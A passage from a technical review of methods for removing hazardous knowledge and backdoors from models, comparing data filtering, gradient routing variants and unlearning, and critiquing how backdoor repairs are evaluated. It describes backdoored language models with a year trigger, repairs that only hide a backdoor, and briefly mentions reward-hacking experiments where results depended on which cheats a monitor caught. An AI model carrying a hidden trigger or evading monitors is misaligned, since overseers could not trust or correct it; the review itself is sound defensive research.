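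compute penalty = 1 − C′/C

A penalty of 95 percent means the model does only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a twentieth of the compute. The table's last column shows how many steps of retraining on a mixture of biology and other articles it took to bring the biology loss back to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Penalty on biology | On related subjects | On general subjects | Steps to relearn |
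|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because all the models trained for the same number of steps, and the filtered models used more of those steps on general articles.

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, and at any given loss on the other subjects its biology loss was higher than either filter's. The difference between 95 and 99 percent is a factor of five in compute (one twentieth versus one hundredth). The exact value is uncertain because the smallest model used to fit the conversion took about 1.8 percent of the full compute, and anything below that is extrapolated. Repeating the experiment with military history and warfare as the target gave similar results.

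The 38 percent penalty on related subjects is a serious drawback. Shilov and colleagues fairly present it as an advantage over the strict filter, but nobody had labelled the articles on those subjects for removal, and the weak filter's penalty was only 7 percent. Some of the loss is unavoidable if medical articles depend on biology. The rest is general damage from the method, and the experiment can't separate the two.

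In the relearning test, SGTM took as long to relearn biology as the strictly filtered model, while a model treated with RMU recovered in 50 steps. A worse model might learn more slowly, so the researchers also retrained filtered models from earlier checkpoints that matched SGTM's loss on general subjects. In that comparison, SGTM took about as long as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had suppressed part of the knowledge without removing it.

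### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM only with filters that remove whole articles. Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens works much better. In their first version, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In their second, a placeholder also replaces each of those tokens, so the model never reads them.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web text. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as a model trained with the placeholder, and about one thirtieth to match a model trained with document filtering. Both gaps widened as the models grew. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores dropped only slightly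 in biology and not at all in other subjects.

These figures use almost the same measure as the Wikipedia penalties, where SGTM's 99 percent corresponds to one hundredth of the compute. They show that SGTM has not been tested against its strongest competitor, token filtering, but they don't show that token filtering is better, because the corpora, targets and model sizes all differ.

Token filtering needs a label for every token, which no existing dataset supplies. Rathi and Radford created these labels using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into separate features. They used a language model to pick out the features that respond to medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token that did. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used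 it to label the whole corpus.

#### What noisy labels do to the filter

The best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. To simulate a worse one, Rathi and Radford flipped each of its decisions with probability r before training models of up to 521 million parameters. The resulting error rate is

1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r = 0.11 + 0.78r

so flipping a tenth of the decisions raises the error rate to about 19 percent. The first few points of added error did most of the damage. Beyond that the filter was already so weak that further errors made little difference. This agrees with the bilingual experiment, where filtering lost much of its effect after missing a small share of the Spanish.

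A developer who can't improve the classifier can lower its threshold, so that it misses less and flags more. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3 to 50 percent. Removing more text separated medicine from other subjects better, if the model was large enough. They reason that an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest, and that a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. However, models trained this way were worse at everything for a given amount of compute, so lowering the threshold doesn't fully make up for a weak classifier.

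The labels used to train the classifier matter less. A classifier trained on sentence or document labels marked individual tokens almost as well as one trained on token labels. When a small, poor classifier supplied the labels, a larger token classifier trained on them outperformed it, but a larger document classifier did worse than the small one that supplied its labels. The token classifier's result is encouraging for developers with only crude labels, because a poor classifier's mistakes follow a pattern, unlike random flips.

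Filtering also has to start early. Starting it 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. An improved classifier introduced halfway through pretraining therefore can't make up for what the earlier one missed.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their favourable trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Their largest models were far too small to test this.

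### One training run for several filtered models

Filtering and SGTM produce a model without the target knowledge, but a developer may also want a version that has it, perhaps for a vetted virology laboratory. SGTM is poorly suited to this. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model had an 85 percent compute penalty on biology because so few of its weights could learn from biology articles. With a larger reserved part and weaker masks, the penalty was 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent after.

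Roland and colleagues, who work mostly at the company AE Studio and collaborated with Anthropic, designed Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) for this purpose. They published the method in July 2026. It adds a small module of extra neurons to each layer for every restricted subject, alongside a large core that is always active:

- On general text, the core learns. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is active and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.
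- On virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns, but the core learns only with a set probability.

At deployment, the developer leaves out the modules that a user should not have. The probability in the second rule sets how strictly the method separates the subjects. Performance here is the compute ratio C′/C defined above, so 1 means as good as a normal model, and lower is better for deleted topics. In a test on children's stories, raising this probability from 0 to 1 improved performance on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised performance on the deleted topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

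#### Four restricted subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. The developer could choose among five versions of the model, one with no modules and four with one module each.

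A single GRAM run came close to the results of five separate filtered models on general text, the subject kept and the subjects removed. It also resisted retraining on about half a million tokens from each removed subject roughly as well as filtering did. Its performance on virology was as good with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, so turning each module on or off gives 16 possible versions.

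A simpler method did equally well in most of these tests. It trains a model on general text only, freezes its weights, and trains a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) on each restricted subject. However, the adapters interfered with one another when several were active, and the method did no better than filtering when labels were missing.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind a normal model of the same size on the removed subjects. In a summary on Anthropic's research blog, they report that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones, and that Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

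#### What the missing labels test

All of those results assume correct labels. GRAM removed more than filtering did in the experiment with half the labels missing, which used models with 400 million parameters. Its compute ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for filtering. To get good results, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10 percent of a normal layer's neurons to 1.25 percent. They tested only the version with every module deleted, so the experiment does not show whether a vetted user would still get a good virology model.

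Half of the text in this experiment had no labels, but the labels on the rest were correct. The unlabelled half was identified in training, and GRAM kept every module active on it so that the virology module could absorb unlabelled virology. A virology paper that a classifier confidently marks as general text is harder to handle, because GRAM would train the core on it, usually with the virology module switched off. Nobody has tested this case or false alarms. False alarms may harm GRAM less than SGTM because GRAM's core still learns from some of the flagged text.

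In a longer online discussion, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues say that the advantages over LoRA come from two isolated experiments and may not hold in general. They also want to know what happens when label errors are not random.

### Training against the flagged documents

A developer can also use the documents that a filter removes, by training the model to predict them less well (gradient ascent). In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the 20 percent of a web corpus that a classifier ranked as most medical. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical 5 percent of the corpus. This changed the loss on general text little. At about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to retrain the model as after filtering alone, though the amount was still small, at 2.1 million tokens instead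 of 0.1 million.

A stricter threshold for gradient ascent than for removal makes sense because false alarms do more harm in ascent. A false alarm in the removed fifth deprives the model of some useful text, and one in the top 5 percent also trains the model against that text. A missed document remains in ordinary training, and the ascent steps can counteract it only if their effect extends beyond the documents they use.

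Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, so DETER's tolerance for label errors is unknown. The closest evidence is a test on a 113-million-parameter model in which they skipped the filter and trained on all the medical text. The ascent steps still made retraining harder, but the trade-off with general performance was much worse than with filtering. Glarou and Jaggi did not compare DETER with SGTM.

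### Choosing by error rate and cost

| Approach | Missed target data | False alarms | Errors that follow a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | Tested at 64 million parameters | Tested at 64 million | A real classifier with unknown error rates |
| Token filtering | Random flips, up to 521 million | Random flips, up to 521 million | Classifiers trained on weak or coarse labels |
| GRAM | Half of the labels missing, 400 million | Not tested | Not tested |
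| DETER | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Filtering is the best choice when the classifier misses almost none of the target data, which in the bilingual experiment meant well under 1 percent. Few classifiers for hazardous knowledge will miss so little without many false alarms. At perfect recall, SGTM forgets no better than filtering, and its loss of general performance is largest.

If the classifier misses more than that, the developer can lower the threshold and filter tokens, provided false alarms do little harm. This is the case when general text is plentiful and nobody needs the neighbouring subjects. False alarms do much more harm to a model meant for medical research, as the strict Wikipedia filter's 67 percent penalty on related subjects shows.

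SGTM is attractive when the labels miss between 1 and about 40 percent of the target and a stricter filter would remove too much related knowledge. Its compute penalty on general subjects is about 5 percent, based on the Wikipedia model, or perhaps 20 percent, based on the bilingual one. A developer who would otherwise train several filtered models has a reason to use GRAM even with good labels, because one run replaces five. GRAM also removes more than filtering when half of the labels are missing.

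These error rates don't apply if the classifier misses an entire subfield. SGTM and GRAM depend on unlabelled documents resembling labelled ones, and lowering the threshold helps only if the classifier scores the missed documents fairly high. A developer who suspects such a gap would gain more from having experts label a sample of the text that passed the filter than from switching methods.

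## Judging removal against what the model keeps

A developer who reports that a backdoor or a capability is gone may mean that the bad output has stopped, that the right output has returned, or that nobody can easily restore the old ability. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose a repair makes a ten-class image classifier guess at random whenever a photograph has the white corner. The attack success rate falls to about 10 percent, but the classifier is now wrong about nine in ten of those photographs.

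### What attack success rate misses

A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee that the model still works, because a network that guesses on every image rarely gives the attacker's class. *TARE* (2026) reports that an early implementation of a pruning defence left some networks with 10 percent accuracy on ordinary images, yet these networks met the criterion for a successful repair. When the experimenters limited the same defence's accuracy loss to two points, the average attack success rate across fourteen backdoored CIFAR10 networks was still 51 percent.

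A replication from early 2026 measured the problem in language models. A researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to give a fixed refusal, "I am sorry. I can not help with that", whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The researcher then tried two repairs from an earlier paper, *Backdoor Attribution*. One switches off the attention heads most involved in the backdoor. The other adds up the average activity of those heads on triggered prompts and subtracts the sum from one layer.

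The earlier paper counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the exact sentence. The replication used 256 new prompts with the trigger, and another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. With 32 heads switched off, Llama still refused about 99 percent of the prompts. It produced the exact sentence for only 65 percent, so by the earlier paper's measure the repair seemed to work about a third of the time. In 58 cases the model had only changed the wording, for example to "We are sorry".

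The researcher therefore proposed a measure based on the quality of the answers:

behavioural attack success = 1 − (good answers with the trigger / good answers expected without it)

The table applies both measures to the subtraction repair.

| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected without the trigger | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers with the trigger, after repair | 30.5% | 20.7% |
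| Reduction in attack success, exact sentence | 95% | 75% |
| Reduction in behavioural attack success | 46% | 28% |

The measures disagree more than the Llama figures show, because the best layer depends on which measure is used. Subtracting at layer 20 best suppressed the exact sentence, but subtracting at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. A developer who chose the layer by attack success rate would get mostly reworded refusals.

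The researcher checked 280 of Gemini's classifications by hand and estimated that about 95 percent were correct, so classification errors can't explain a gap this large. But the test covers only one backdoor, and a refusal is unusually easy to reword.

Overall accuracy on ordinary inputs can also hide damage to a single class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that removing a backdoor can particularly harm the class the attacker chose. If a repaired CIFAR10 classifier lost 20 points of accuracy on aeroplanes and none on other classes, its overall accuracy would fall only two points. A developer should therefore check each class separately, starting with the one the attacker chose.

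Comparing published repairs is harder still because researchers test them in different ways. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found inconsistent measures, set-ups and assumptions about the attacker. They then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and found that effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up.

### Relearning tests

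A relearning test briefly retrains the repaired model on some of the target data and measures how fast the old behaviour returns. In a typical design for language models, *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) first unlearns a tenth of the dataset, then fine-tunes the model on a random tenth of what it was meant to forget. It measures the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce the rest of an answer, and compares the result with a model trained only on the retained data. Testing on examples left out of the retraining matters because a model can learn the retraining examples afresh even if it had truly forgotten them.

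Tests of a model's outputs can't replace this, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove with a simple construction. Take a perfectly repaired network g and the original backdoored network f. Let h_g and h_f be their last layers of hidden features, and V the weights that turn g's features into its output. Now build a network that contains both sets of features but gives f's a weight of zero:

output(x) = V h_g(x) + 0 × h_f(x)

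This network answers every input exactly as g does, so it passes any test of attack success, healing or retained performance. But it still contains everything f computed about the trigger. A few training steps on triggered images could reconnect the backdoor, because the gradient for each zero weight is the output error multiplied by the feature's activity, and a zero weight doesn't make either factor zero.

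Networks repaired in practice can behave like this contrived one. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retrained repaired image classifiers for five passes through 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. For two of the leading defences, the attack success rate returned to about 82 and 85 percent on average. Clean networks barely learned the backdoor from the same images. The backdoor did not return if the repair had used images with the real trigger and their correct labels, which is encouraging for developers who have identified the trigger.

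The 2026 experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues have better controls. A single training step on eight poisoned images undid their last-layer edit. It raised the attack success rate to 97 percent for a patch, 100 percent for a faint noise pattern and 76 percent for a slight warping of the image, compared with 1 to 2 percent for a clean network. When they edited a middle layer instead, the backdoor took about five steps to return.

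They also looked for the trigger inside the network by training a new output layer on the features just before the edit. This recovered the noise backdoor 100 percent of the time. It also succeeded 58 percent of the time on a clean network, so part of the 100 percent reflects how easy the pattern is to learn. For the patch, the figures were 94 percent for the edited network and 1.5 percent for the clean one.

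A developer with a partial list of the poison cannot train a clean network for comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a second control that does not need one. They retrained the edited networks on a new trigger of the same type. After one step, the new trigger worked only 1 to 6 percent of the time, so the old trigger did not return quickly just because the network learns any trigger quickly. The new trigger must be different enough from the old one. They had first planned to use a second noise image, but it already set off the original noise backdoor 99.9 percent of the time. With 50 identified images, a developer could keep eight for this test and use the other 42 for the repair.

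#### How fast language models relearn

Most unlearning methods for language models do badly on relearning tests. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) found that most methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten subject to below 40 percent, compared with about 35 percent for guessing. Training for one pass on similar but different data raised accuracy above 45 percent, and five passes raised it to about 50. Rathi and Radford counted how many medical tokens a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to catch up with one that had trained on all the medical text. It needed 13 times as many after token filtering with placeholders as after unlearning with RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU. Both gaps grew with model size. Shilov and colleagues found a similar difference between RMU and gradient masking.

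The target knowledge may return rapidly because unlearning teaches the model to suppress it instead of erasing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn this suppression, and the knowledge resurfaces when further training disturbs those neurons.

Retraining can restore forgotten facts even when the new text doesn't contain them. According to *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general text, and what mattered most was how close the text's topic was to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds instead that sentence form matters more. In its example, questions about other people in the same format restored the forgotten answers, while text about the same people in a different format did not. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model for customer service could therefore undo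 the unlearning by accident.

Some methods hold up much better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics from a model, retrained it on two of them and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Models trained on filtered data can resist for longer still. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of hazardous text. But the paper concedes that this is not much training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. It expects collecting high-quality hazardous text to be a bigger obstacle.

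#### Reading the result

A ruined model also learns slowly, so slow relearning isn't proof of good unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 points of accuracy on hazardous questions after RMU removed the knowledge. Some other methods seemed to resist relearning only because the model's general behaviour had already collapsed.

Milder damage seems to have the opposite effect. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. Forgetting that occurred before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 percent usually lasted, while later forgetting was usually reversible. This is probably because a slightly damaged model fails the hazardous questions partly due to the damage, which a little training repairs. A developer who accepts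 some loss of retained performance may therefore get forgetting that doesn't last.

Fast relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a model that never used the target data can still learn the task in one step. The comparison with a clean model addresses this objection when testing for remaining traces, but if the concern is misuse, fast relearning is a problem whatever its cause.

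### Choosing settings without seeing the missed data

Researchers can run these tests because they planted the corruption themselves. A developer has to choose a method's settings using only the identified set and some ordinary data, which may itself be contaminated. Let c be the share of missed examples in the data used for checking, a the model's accuracy on the clean examples, and b the share of missed examples for which it gives the planted label. Then

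measured accuracy = (1 − c) × a + c × b

A successful repair of the white-corner backdoor lowers b from nearly 1 to about 0.1, so measured accuracy falls by about 0.9 × c even if the model's accuracy on clean images is unchanged. In the audit, 450 of the 49,950 remaining images are poisoned, so the fall is about 0.8 percentage points, more than half of the average loss that Schoepf and colleagues reported for Potion on clean test images. With 5,000 swapped labels and a tenth of them found, the fall could be about 8 points, and a developer who rejected every setting that lowered accuracy by more than a point would reject a successful repair.

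A clean validation set solves this problem, but researchers must still choose how to weigh forgetting against accuracy. Goel and colleagues average the two. *Deep Unlearning* (2023), which makes classifiers forget whole classes, multiplies accuracy on the retained classes by the error rate on the forgotten one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take the model's accuracy on clean data and subtract the rate at which it gives the planted label on F.

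These rules can go wrong. Suppose that five of the 50 identified images really are aeroplanes. A completely repaired model should then still classify 10 percent of the images as aeroplanes.

| Setting | Accuracy on clean images | Planted label on F | Average | Product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 90% | 100% | 45 | 0 | −10 |
| Complete repair | 90% | 10% | 90 | 81 | 80 |
| Excessive repair | 82% | 0% | 91 | 82 | 82 |

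All three rules select the excessive repair, which gains ten points on F by misclassifying real aeroplanes and loses eight points everywhere else. Potion's stopping rule would accept the complete repair, because it allows some planted labels on F. A developer can avoid this mistake by excluding images that already belonged to the attacker's class from the score, if someone can identify them.

### When the audit finds only the easy cases

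These rules all assume that the missed examples respond to the repair in the same way as the identified ones. Goel and colleagues state this assumption and justify it by the random audit. When it holds, a simple rule can work well. With a random tenth of the poison identified, the rule that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used picked the better of two layers to edit in 29 of 30 cases with the patch and noise triggers.

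But a random choice of images to inspect gives a random sample of the poison only if the inspectors recognise every poisoned image they see. Suppose that 300 of the 500 poisoned images have a bright white corner and 200 have a corner so faint that nobody notices it. Every image in F then has the bright corner. If v is the share of the poison that inspectors can recognise, s the attack success rate for that kind and u the rate for the other kind, then

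true attack success = v × s + (1 − v) × u

The developer can measure only s. A repair that disables the bright corner but not the faint one would score perfectly on F, yet the attack would still work on 40 percent of a test set with the same mixture.

More labels of the same sort don't help, because the staff would still miss the 200 faint images even if they inspected all 50,000. Holding back part of F as a test doesn't help either, because the held-back images also have bright corners. Exact unlearning doesn't remove the effect of images left out of F. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that an exact method is "only as good as its deletion request". They built a classifier for which deletion matched retraining in all 96 backdoor tests, so it kept the backdoor just as retraining did.

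Researchers have rarely tested audits that are biased in this way. The closest evidence comes from the reward-hacking experiments with gradient routing, where the result depended on which cheats the monitor could detect.

A developer can check whether F is representative by choosing the repair's settings with examples from one source, such as the audit, and testing the result on examples from another, such as user complaints. If the repair works much better on the audited examples, F was not representative. Even if it works equally well on both, there could still be a kind of corruption that neither source detects.

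### How a single score hides a failure

Researchers often compare methods by reducing many results to one number, which can hide failures. REM's combined score is the product of healed and retained accuracy, so a failure on either lowers the score for that run. Averaging these scores over different corruptions hides the failure.

Suppose one method heals 95 percent of random errors and 95 percent of swapped labels, but only 10 percent of images with a trigger. If it keeps 90 percent accuracy throughout, its products are 85.5, 85.5 and 9, which average 60. A second method with the same accuracy that heals 67 percent of each corruption also averages about 60. The averages are nearly equal even though the first method would be useless against a backdoor. Schoepf and colleagues point out the same problem in their own results, where gradient ascent had a surprisingly good average although it failed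 on whole groups of tasks.

Multiplying healing by retained accuracy also makes the two interchangeable. A model that heals 60 percent and keeps 90 percent accuracy gets the same 54 points as one that heals 90 percent and keeps 60 percent accuracy, even though the second is probably too inaccurate to be useful.

Reporting each corruption separately, along with the worst result, would solve the first problem. For the second, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) runs each method with many settings and plots those that no other setting beats on both forgetting and retained performance. Readers can then choose the trade-off that suits their purpose. But the plot includes settings that a developer could identify as good only by measuring the true outcome. For a developer with partial labels, the more relevant result is the one a method reaches when a rule chooses its settings using only F.

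### When wanted and unwanted abilities share knowledge

Removal methods cause some performance loss that better methods could avoid. For backdoors, this may be nearly all of the loss. *TARE* measures it by applying each defence to a twin network that never contained a backdoor. Four defences that always removed the backdoor lowered accuracy by 2.73 points. Subtracting the twin's loss under the same defences left an estimated loss of zero, give or take about 0.4 points, from removing the backdoor itself.

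Capabilities are different because they can depend on knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Suppose every fact needed for a dangerous procedure is also necessary for some harmless task, and the model is good at combining facts. If the model keeps all of its harmless abilities, it still has everything it needs for the procedure. To make it incapable, the developer must remove a shared fact or weaken its ability to combine facts, and either will make it worse at something harmless. This is true of any method, including retraining with perfect labels. Training the model to refuse avoids this loss and stops the bad output, but the model keeps the dangerous ability.

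Researchers call this overlap "entanglement". *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) measures how mixed the examples to forget and the examples to keep are in an image classifier's internal representation, and identifies this as one of the factors that determine how difficult unlearning is.

The loss to the retained data can be calculated for the projection edit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The edit first rescales the layer's activity so that the retained data vary equally in all p directions. Deleting any k of them therefore removes k/p of that variation. Deleting one direction out of 512 removes 0.2 percent, and in the backdoor experiments the edit lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The harm still depends on what else the deleted direction represents. If most of the people who ask a company to delete their data are in one age group, the edit may delete a direction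 related to age and change the predictions for everyone else in that group.

Entanglement probably also makes forgetting less durable. A model that retains ordinary biology knowledge needs less retraining to answer hazardous questions than one that has none. To make the removal last, a developer may therefore have to remove some related knowledge too, as the strict Wikipedia filter did, and accept a model that is worse at medicine and chemistry.
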